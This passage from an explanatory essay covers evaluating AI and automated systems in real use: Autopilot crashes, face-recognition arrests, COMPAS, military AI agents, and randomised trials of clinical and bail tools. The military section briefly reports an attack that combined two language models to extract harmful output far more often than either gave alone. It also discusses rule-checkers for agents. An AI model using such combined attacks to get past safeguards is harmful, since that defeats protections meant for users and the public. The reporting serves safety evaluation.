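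The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor, because it let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they designed them for. Tesla shortened the time before a warning and locked drivers out of Autopilot after three warnings, but left the steering function available on any road with adequate lane markings.

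Less than three years later, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how, in March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing the highway from a private driveway, killing the Tesla's driver.

A later regulatory report, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers many more crashes, 956 in all. Investigators set aside 489 that lacked data, were another driver's fault or were unrelated to the inquiry. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions, some of which were outside Tesla's recommendations. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. These counts show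 that many drivers were not doing what the design required of them, but they do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it, which would require the number of miles driven each way.

Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings and controls. Four months later, after learning of 20 more crashes, the regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). By January 2026 nearly 99% of the cars had received the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this does not measure whether drivers were paying attention.

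### From a face match to an arrest

Police face recognition compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. Testing of this technology goes back decades, and the National Academies count more than 300 companies and other organisations in NIST's evaluations. In NIST's 2018 evaluation, the most accurate algorithm failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a database of about 12 million people. But those searches used mostly good-quality portraits, and the right person was in the database. A police officer with a still from a shop camera may have a poor image of someone who is not in the database.

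In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home for stealing watches from a shop, which he had not done, and held him for about 30 hours. A face recognition search had matched a poor surveillance image of a man in a baseball cap to an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The report that Michigan State Police sent to Detroit carried a notice that the match was only an investigative lead, not probable cause for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had only watched the video and had not seen the theft in person.

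On paper, a person had confirmed the software's suggestion, but the confirmation added very little evidence. Suppose one person in 10,000 looks enough like the thief for a witness to pick him from a line-up, and witnesses pick only such people. If the police suspect a man because they found a stolen watch in his flat, being picked is strong evidence against him, since an innocent suspect would be picked only once in 10,000 times. But a database of ten million people contains about 1,000 innocent people who look enough like the thief, and the software is built to find them. A witness will probably pick anyone near the top of its list, whether he is guilty or not.

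A witness who views a line-up after a face search repeats the software's comparison, often with the same bad photograph. Even someone who saw the crime can pick the person the software wrongly matched. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a search matched her old police photograph and the victim picked it from a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

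Two of the four departures occurred in the Williams case. The photograph was worse than those behind the best test results, and police treated a lead as though it were close to proof. Better photographs would not have fixed the second problem. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They now need independent evidence linking the person to the crime, such as a phone record or a stolen watch. This restores a check on the match because such evidence does not depend on what the suspect looks like. Nobody has a national count of US arrests that followed face searches, so nobody can say how often the older practice went wrong.

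### A treatment score in a sentencing hearing

When a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013, his file included a score from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool used in American courts. Prosecutors had linked Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a police officer. He scored high on all three of the tool's risk scales. The judge cited the score among the reasons for ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

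According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in *State v. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS was meant to help the state's corrections department make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole. The report prepared for the sentencing included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court cited a New York study which found that the reoffending scale predicted satisfactorily among people on probation, but nobody had completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population.

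One can defend extending COMPAS to sentencing. Judges are supposed to consider whether a defendant is dangerous, and without a score they guess. If COMPAS predicts reoffending among people on probation, it probably predicts it to some extent among people awaiting sentence too.

But a prediction good enough for one decision may not be good enough for another. Let *B* be the harm avoided by acting on a person who would otherwise reoffend, and *C* the harm of acting on one who would not. Acting is worthwhile if the risk *p* satisfies

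$$p\,B>(1-p)\,C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If unnecessary counselling does a quarter as much harm as useful counselling prevents, it is worth offering to anyone whose risk exceeds 20%. If an unnecessary prison term does four times as much harm as a useful one prevents, the risk has to exceed 80%. A person with a 50% risk would therefore qualify for counselling but not for prison, although the score is equally accurate in both cases. The score also does not predict how prison would change the risk. To compare sentences, the judge would need a risk estimate for each one, just as a doctor needs the risk of death with and without treatment.

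The trial judge, who was the human check on the COMPAS score, later said that the score had only corroborated other findings and that Loomis's sentence would have been the same without it. If the judge was mistaken, the score influenced a prison term, a use for which nobody had tested it. Neither Loomis nor an appeal court could tell from the record whether the judge was right, and the company kept the weights in its formula secret.

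The Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a score alongside other evidence, but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the decisive factor in a sentence. Reports containing a score must now include written cautions, such as one about the lack of validation in Wisconsin. Like the warnings in Tesla's manual, these cautions leave the person to limit the use.

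### Systems without a list of uses

In all three cases, somebody had written down what the system was for. The developers of a general-purpose chatbot cannot do so in a way that helps testers. "Answering questions" is accurate but too broad to test, and any list of specific tasks will leave out most of what people do. People use the same chatbot to draft a will, ask about a rash and rehearse a difficult conversation, sometimes within an hour. Testers therefore have no anticipated use to compare with actual use, and the untested share *w* may be most of the use instead of 5%.

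If testers tried to build a list anyway, 50 tasks, 10 kinds of user and 20 sets of conditions would give them 10,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% in each would take 300 tests without a failure, or three million tests in all. In practice they would need fewer because skill at one task carries over to similar ones, but they would then have to show how far it carries over. In the Oxford experiment, high scores on medical exam questions did not carry over to conversations about the same medical conditions.

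A more practical approach is to sample real conversations after release, with users' permission, and test on those. This works well for common uses, but a dangerous use that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would be missing from about 90% of samples of 10,000 conversations. Testers therefore also have to look for rare uses in which a failure would do serious harm.

### Agents in military command

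An agent chooses its own steps, so fixing its task does not determine what it will do. This is a pressing problem in military command. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders, and it promised rigorous testing. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine what rigorous testing can mean for such agents in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken.

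| What testers assume | How an agent in command can break it |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, and a sample can stand for each class | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that shields the main attack both count as "reassignments" |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides which ships' sensors to query |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins the network with its own rules of engagement |
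| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Two staffs give the agent the same problem and get different plans |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent carries its own inferences from one watch to the next |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, and nobody can tell new intelligence from a misread order |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Supply, strike and surveillance plans are each sound but assume different troop positions |
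| A person can supervise | Recommendations arrive faster than officers can consider them |

Each row also makes the rule of three less reliable. In repeated trials, for example, suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and see no failures. If the runs within a scenario nearly always go the same way, the testers have evidence from roughly 30 cases, not 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearer 10% than 0.1%. They learn more from each scenario when the runs vary widely, but only if the agent starts afresh each time, because an agent that remembers earlier runs is no longer the system they first tested.

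Testing the parts of a system separately can be badly misleading. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained harmful output from two language models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but the attacker succeeded 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that a team of agents isn't necessarily safe just because its members are. It provides little evidence of how often a team would fail by accident, since the attack was deliberate and didn't involve a command system.

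Richard and colleagues want armies to record which recommendations officers reject, and why, because approval rates are a poor guide to how carefully officers supervise an agent. Supervisors do sometimes intervene. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* recounts how a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, beat a human pilot in simulation. When researchers put it in a real aircraft, the safety pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited people in the simulator. It is unclear whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or just alarming, but either way the simulation had tested the program without the person who would have to sit in the cockpit. The pilots' situation also differed greatly from that of an officer approving a stream of reassignments, because they were watching a single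 aircraft and their own lives were at stake.

The argument about the eight assumptions rests mostly on reasoning about how agents work. The command scenarios are invented, Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. But a military that wants to rely on its existing tests has to explain why the assumptions still hold, which seems hard to do for several of them.

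### Restricting what a system may do

One obvious response is to keep people and agents within the tested uses, and Richard and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that the public record cannot support broad claims about an agent's behaviour, but that narrower claims may be supportable once the methods mature. A military could approve an agent for one role under stated conditions and place a rule-checker between the agent and its tools. For example, if the agent tries to move a unit that is in contact with the enemy, the checker blocks the order until a commander authorises it. Engineers can prove properties of such rules in advance, but not of the agent's reasoning.

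Blocking untested uses can greatly reduce the bound on the overall failure rate. Suppose untested uses make up 5% of all use and would fail 20% of the time. If a technical block stops nine-tenths of them, they fall to about 0.5% of the remaining use, and the overall bound falls from 1.1% to 0.2%. A contract that forbids the same uses costs less, but it works only on people who read it and care. If it deterred half of the untested use, the bound would be 0.6%. The developer may also remain legally responsible for foreseeable misuse.

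People can rely too much on an automated system even when its use is restricted to certain places. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on selected highways (The Truth About Cars, *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight*), the kind of restriction that Autopilot lacked. In 2024, Fords using it crashed on interstates in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in other cars. NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering, by driver or system, in the moments before either crash. Both drivers were distracted, and the Philadelphia driver was also speeding and impaired by alcohol. In findings quoted by Collision Repair Mag, the agency attributed both failures to respond to overreliance on the automation. NTSB has since called for better driver monitoring and for federal guidelines on complacency, misuse and maximum speeds.

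A system limited to certain conditions also needs a way to detect when it has left them. This is easier when the limit is a road on a map than when it depends on the weather. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Full Self-Driving, a Tesla driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla had added software to recognise when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software missed common problems such as glare, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. By Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Keeping a military system within its tested conditions is harder still, because an enemy will try to create situations that the tests left out. A rule-checker that stops unauthorised orders will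 also pass a mistaken order if it is authorised.

Even restrictions that work prevent some good uses. A general-purpose chatbot confined to a hundred tested tasks would lose most of what people value in it. The nurse with the fainting teenager would lose an imperfect reading and might turn to something less tested. Suppose the heart-sound program would fail on 20% of the untested 5% of patients, and staff working without it would fail on 30% of them. Restricting the program to the other 95% would lower its own failure rate from 1.1% to 0.1%, but raise the rate across all patients from 1.1% to 1.6%. Before restricting a system, a hospital therefore needs to know how well its staff manage without it, which tests of the system alone don't measure.

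## Trials that test the person and the system together

To learn whether staff do better with a system than without it, researchers have to observe people working both ways. They use four main designs, which cover different parts of the process from data to outcome.

| Design | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The installed system on live cases, with the inputs that staff really produce | How people respond to the output, and whether anyone benefits |
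| Reader study | People's decisions on stored cases, with and without the output | How staff produce the inputs, the pressure of live work, and what happens to the patient |
| Before-and-after comparison | The whole path, in ordinary work | What would have changed anyway |
| Randomised trial | The whole path, against a fair comparison group | Other places, later versions of the system and slow effects |

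A silent trial of the heart-sound program would run it for a few months on whatever recordings the practice's doctors make, without showing them the results. This would reveal problems such as noisy rooms and skipped recordings. To count missed cases, the practice would also have to scan some patients the program didn't flag. The trial can stop a bad system before it reaches patients, but it can't show whether using the program helps them, because nobody acts on the output and so the program can't alter outcomes.

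Most of the experiments on reliance described earlier were reader studies, in which researchers know the right answers, can plant errors, and can have the same person judge the same cases with and without the system. But the readers don't record anything or treat anyone, and they may remember a case from the previous round.

In a before-and-after comparison, a practice switches the program on and compares the months before and after. Suppose it diagnosed 20 patients with valve disease in the six months before and 30 in the six months after. The increase could also have come from an awareness campaign. If diagnoses at similar practices without the program rose from 20 to 27 over the same months, the program probably accounts for about 3 of the 10 extra diagnoses, provided diagnoses would otherwise have risen by the same amount at all the practices.

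A randomised trial assigns people at random to get the tool or not, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Of the four designs, only this one covers the whole path and also gives a fair comparison. But it is slow, and its results apply to a version of the tool that users may already have replaced.

### Why people are the bottleneck

A developer can run a model on 20,000 recordings overnight. In *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) write that testers of most military systems might at best get "tens of test participants", each with time for a few cases. They add that a system with 95% reliability may do worse in use than one with 90% if users struggle to make up for the more reliable system's errors. Testing the system alone on more cases would not reveal this.

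Giving each participant more cases helps less than one might expect, because a careful doctor is careful with all her patients. Let *k* be the number of people, *m* the number of cases each one handles, and ρ the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between people. The cases are then worth as much as

$$n_{eff}=\frac{k\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 doctors and ρ = 0.05, 10 cases each are worth 138 independent cases, 100 each are worth 336, and 1,000 each are worth 393. The total can never exceed *k*/ρ, or 400.

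Researchers can recover much of this loss by having each doctor work both with and without the system and comparing her results. This works badly if she learns something from the system, because she will also apply it to cases she later handles without the system.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see patients there without a doctor. AI Consult, a tool in the clinics' electronic records, uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes as she moves from one field to the next. It shows green if it finds no problem and yellow for advice she can ignore. A red alert opens a window she must acknowledge before continuing.

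*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool reached this form by trial and error. Officers had to click a button to use the first version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the check automatic. It considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about reversing it. Penda also relaxed the criteria for red alerts about missing history, because officers start to ignore a tool that alerts them too often.

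Penda gave the automatic version to half its clinicians, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians checked the records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Those percentages are relative. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14. Together, the relative and absolute figures imply that physicians found treatment errors in roughly 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. But most of the errors apparently made no difference that patients noticed. In follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

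The physicians also judged clinicians' written notes. If an alert prompts an officer to record a question she had asked anyway, it improves her notes without improving her care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which was another reason to want a stricter test.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that test, which appeared in Nature Medicine in 2026. Between April and July 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had the tool for one patient could carry its lessons over to the next. The earlier study gives some support for this worry. During it, the share of visits in which the tool's initial output was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, perhaps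 because they had learned to avoid the mistakes. (Penda was also still adjusting the tool in the early months, so learning may not explain the whole fall.)

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

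Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

### Why the raw rates and the adjusted ratio disagree

The raw rates are slightly worse with the tool and correspond to an odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted ratio of 0.77 points towards a benefit. Both can be correct if the officers with the tool happened to work more often in clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in each of two clinics:

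| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The overall failure rate is still higher with the tool, because three-quarters of the patients in that group came from the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis accounts for such differences by allowing each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate.

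Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their data, but the most likely cause is the mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Randomising 103 officers balances the groups much less reliably than randomising 9,691 patients would.

The adjusted ratio is therefore the fairer estimate, but it is uncertain, with an interval running from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. These are weaker evidence of agreement than 14 independent results would be, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

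### What the officers did with the alerts

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised a red alert. The panel rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in another 42.4%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice to follow the advice or not was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

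These records help show how outdated the result is. A model newer than GPT-4o might notice problems that GPT-4o missed. But among the red alerts, better advice could improve at most the roughly 8% in which the panel did not rate the advice as safe and appropriate. Officers did not fully follow the advice in ten times as many alerts. A hospital that installs a better model and changes nothing else may therefore see only a small improvement.

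### No benefit, too few events, or the wrong outcome

In *Key Finding*, Pkhakadze (2026) presents the trial as showing no benefit over standard care. This fairly describes what patients in the trial experienced, but it is a poor guide to what the tool can do. The result was not statistically significant, and Agweyu and colleagues' confidence interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial leaves open any effect in that range.

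Another reading is that the trial was too small. Its planners wanted to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that gives advice. For a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent patients needed in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, which is close to the effect the trial estimated, requires about 10,800 independent patients per group, or 21,600 in all. The planners assumed that 90 patients seen by the same officer would provide as much information as 60 independent patients, which implies a ρ of about 0.0056. On that assumption, 103 officers could not provide the equivalent of more than about 18,000 independent patients, however long the trial ran. Penda has little more than a hundred officers,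 so a conclusive trial would probably have to include other clinics.

The outcome may also be too remote from what the tool does. Most people with a cough or a fever get better whatever a clinician writes, and untreated high blood pressure rarely causes trouble within 14 days. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate, and the officer listened to his chest and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the fever had passed, the trial could have counted the visit as a success. A two-week outcome can miss this kind of benefit, though one case can't show how often that happens.

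Outcomes closer to the tool gave mixed results. In 2,000 reviewed visits, officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, and the model cost $0.04. But the trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics for fever, the treatment of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition, where better decisions should have shown up directly. (Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients.)

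AI Consult probably improves short-term recovery in these clinics only slightly or not at all. Clinics with weaker care might gain more, since Penda already had regular audits and an older set of automatic reminders.

Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes, but they are rare. They affected 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Simulations suggested that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference, and the organisers decided not to extend this one.

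### A stethoscope that stayed in the drawer

AI Consult ran automatically, but a tool that a doctor has to pick up can fail earlier, if the doctor doesn't use it. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope that records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds and reports whether it detects signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease. They randomly assigned 96 British general practices (701,933 registered patients) to receive the device and training, while another 109 practices (851,242 patients) carried on as usual.

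After a year, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the practices assigned the stethoscope was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). This is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned a tool with everyone not assigned it, whether or not anyone used it. Nearly all the patients in the analysis were never examined with the stethoscope.

In August 2025, after a conference presentation, the Guardian had already reported a different analysis, in which patients examined with the device were twice as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure. The exact figure was 2.33 times (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.26). Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician, explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that it came from comparing examined patients with similar patients from the other practices who had seen a clinician face to face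 at least once. The researchers could link records for only about half of the examined patients.

The trial assigned the device to practices at random, but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. A doctor is more likely to use a heart-failure detector when she already suspects heart failure. Suppose she suspects it in 100 of 1,000 breathless patients, and 20 of those 100 have it, compared with 18 of the other 900. If she uses the device only on the patients she suspects, the rate of heart failure will be 20% among examined patients and 2% among the rest, even if the device does nothing. Matching patients by age and medical history removes part of this difference, but her suspicion is not in the records. A commenter on StatsChat quotes the paper's finding that the examined patients were older and had more high blood pressure and kidney disease.

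The intention-to-treat result offers a way to check the 2.33. Let *q* be the share of a practice's heart failure diagnoses that would have come from the examined patients even without the device, and *R* the factor by which the device multiplies diagnoses among them. If the device affects nobody else,

$$\text{overall rate ratio}=1+q\,(R-1).$$

Doctors made 12,725 examinations with the device, so they examined at most 1.8% of registered patients. These patients were at higher risk than average, so *q* was probably larger than 1.8%. If *q* was 5%, an *R* of 2.33 would have raised the overall ratio to 1.07, above the interval's upper limit of 1.02. At the same *q*, that limit corresponds to an *R* of 1.4. The device may have helped the patients doctors examined with it, but probably by much less than the headlines suggested.

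Imperial BRC, a research centre that supported the trial, gives a more favourable account in *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*. It states that the technology worked well and attributes the overall result mainly to doctors not using it consistently. According to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026), 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or rarely used it after 12 months, and one of the researchers said that it added steps and fitted poorly with the record systems. But low use can't explain a conflict between the two figures, because the calculation above already allows for it.

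A health service deciding whether to buy the device for every practice should rely on the 0.94, which includes doctors who have the device but don't use it. A doctor deciding whether to use it on a patient would want to know *R*, for which the trial gives only a rough upper limit. To measure *R* properly, researchers could randomise individual patients with suspected heart failure to an examination with or without the device. They should count mistakes as well as diagnoses, since Digital Health reports that two-thirds of patients flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it.

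### Showing a risk score to a judge in half of cases

The Kenyan and British trials compared people who had a tool with people who did not. Neither trial had a group in which the system decided alone, so the results don't show whether the system would have done better without the person. Courts would not let a risk score set bail by itself for an experiment, but researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, found a design that still allows the comparison.

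The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risk that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. A local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results for 1,891 people, which for new crimes look like this:

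| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| No cash bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

A judge can make two kinds of mistake about bail: waiving it for someone who then commits a crime, or setting it for someone who would have committed none without it. The second kind can't be observed, because no one sees what a person given bail would have done without it (the "selective labels" problem). But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can still estimate how an AI's recommendations change the number of these mistakes by randomising which cases the judge receives them for.

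The case numbers split defendants at random, so both columns contain about the same share of people who would commit no crime if the judge waived bail. Each of those people either has bail waived or is given bail needlessly. The records show only the first group, whose share rose by 0.7 points when judges saw the score, so the share given bail needlessly must have fallen by 0.7 points. Crimes by people without bail also fell, by 1.1 points. Showing the score therefore reduced the two kinds of mistake by a total of just under 2 points in these data, a change well within the range of chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant change for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

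The same data can test the score alone, because staff calculated it in every case. Nobody knows what would have happened if judges had released the people they set bail for, so this test usually gives a range of answers. For violent crime, though, the published counts are enough to show that following the score alone would have led to more mistakes. With the score hidden, judges set bail in 238 of 943 cases, while the score recommended it in 344. Of the people without bail, 36 later committed a violent crime. Following the score would have meant bail in 106 more cases. Even if all 36 of those people had been given bail, at least 70 more people would have been given it needlessly, for a net increase of at least 34 mistakes.

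Ben-Michael and colleagues reach the same conclusion with more refined bounds. Both the score and Llama 3, which they prompted to act as the judge, would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. Which is preferable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the data support choosing the judge over the score if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, they support choosing the judge even if needless bail is only about a third as bad as a crime, a weighting many people would reject. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so its result is weak evidence of what a language model could do today.

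The final report on the full experiment gives evidence that better decisions might not have changed outcomes much. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that seeing the score moved decisions towards its recommendations. Among people with a high rating of 5 for new crimes, 45% avoided cash bail when the judge saw the score and 58% when she did not. But 28% of all defendants committed a new crime with the score shown and 27% with it hidden, and time in jail did not change either.

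Griffin and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that people with high and low ratings behaved rather similarly, so the score predicted behaviour only weakly. The second is that bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, they estimate. If so, bail decisions based on even a perfect prediction of who will reoffend would prevent little crime.

The same score had the opposite effect on judges in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment there with 9,855 people, in which judges decided from the case file without a hearing. Judges who did not see the score released 18% of defendants without bail, and those who saw it released 24%. Utah's judges were much stricter than the score, whereas the Wisconsin judge was more lenient than it. To predict whether the score will put more or fewer people in jail, a county therefore has to know how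 its own judges decide without it, and can't rely on another county's trial.

These experiments randomised cases, so the same judge worked with and without the score. This avoids the need for a hundred judges, but it assumes that seeing a score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. The Kenyan researchers rejected the equivalent assumption for clinicians. The assumption is more plausible for a judge who reads a number than for a clinician who learns which questions she keeps forgetting, though a judge who sees many scores may still start to imitate them. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices can change the measured effect of a score.

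### Testing against the person and the system

Khosravi and Huo propose that an organisation keep a human-AI team only if the team beats both the person alone and the system alone. They use a melanoma example to show why comparing the team with only one of them is not enough.

Dermatologists judged skin lesions on their own and with two kinds of AI support, giving 1,508 readings with each kind. Each reader gave a probability *p* of melanoma and scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a melanoma and 0 otherwise. A reader who gives a melanoma a probability of 80% scores 0.96, and one who gives it 30% scores 0.51.

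| Support | Gain over the dermatologist alone (standard error) | Gain over the AI alone (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prediction | +0.084 (0.011) | −0.021 (0.011) |
| AI prediction with explanation | +0.071 (0.011) | −0.033 (0.011) |

The last column suggests that the dermatologists made the AI's probabilities worse. A hospital that looked only at the middle column would miss this and conclude that the team works very well. The loss is about twice its standard error for the plain prediction, so it might still be chance, and three times its standard error with explanations.

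Once a team is in daily use, an organisation sees only the team's results. To learn what the person or the system would have done alone, it has to repeat some tasks, and repeating them all would be expensive. Khosravi and Huo's method, TEAM-DESIGN, decides which to repeat. The organisation first runs a small pilot in which the person, the system and the team all do the same tasks. For every later task, it then draws lots separately for a repeat by a person and a repeat by the system. The chance of a repeat by *j*, which stands for either the person or the system, is proportional to

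$$\frac{1}{\Delta_j-\delta_j}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_j\,s_j}{c_j}},$$

up to a maximum of 1 and down to a small minimum. Here Δ is the team's average gain over *j*, and δ is the gain that the organisation requires. The cost of a repeat is *c*, and *s* measures how hard *j*'s result on this task is to predict from what is already known. The weight λ shifts spending towards whichever comparison needs more evidence. If a repeat by an engineer costs four times as much as a repeat by a coding agent and all else is equal, the engineer repeats half as many tasks.

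The gap Δ − δ matters because small gains take far more data to confirm than large ones. If a team beats the person by 0.08 and the system by 0.01, and the results are equally variable, confirming the smaller gain takes 64 times as many tasks. A method that splits the budget evenly between the two comparisons would waste much of it on the larger gain after already confirming it.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, TEAM-DESIGN correctly confirmed in 77% of runs that the team beat both alternatives. A standard method that ignores the difference in difficulty did so in 65%. When the two comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did so in 39% of runs and the standard method in 44%. TEAM-DESIGN wrongly declared success in less than 5% of runs.

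The method suits work that someone can repeat from a stored file, such as reading a scan or fixing a bug. A clinic can't treat the same child both with and without AI Consult and wait two weeks each time for the outcome, so researchers studying such outcomes still have to randomise people or patients. Khosravi and Huo have tested TEAM-DESIGN only on simulated data and on data adapted from a chest X-ray study, so no organisation has yet used it to decide whether to keep a team.

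## Keeping assurance valid after release

A randomised trial in a hospital measures how one version of a tool worked with one group of staff over a few months. Afterwards the software, the staff and the patients change. The hospital therefore needs a record of what its confidence in the tool depends on, and a way to notice when something on that record stops being true.

### An argument for a sepsis alert

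An assurance argument is a case that a system is acceptably safe or effective for a stated use. It starts with a claim and the context in which the claim is meant to hold, then splits the claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each.

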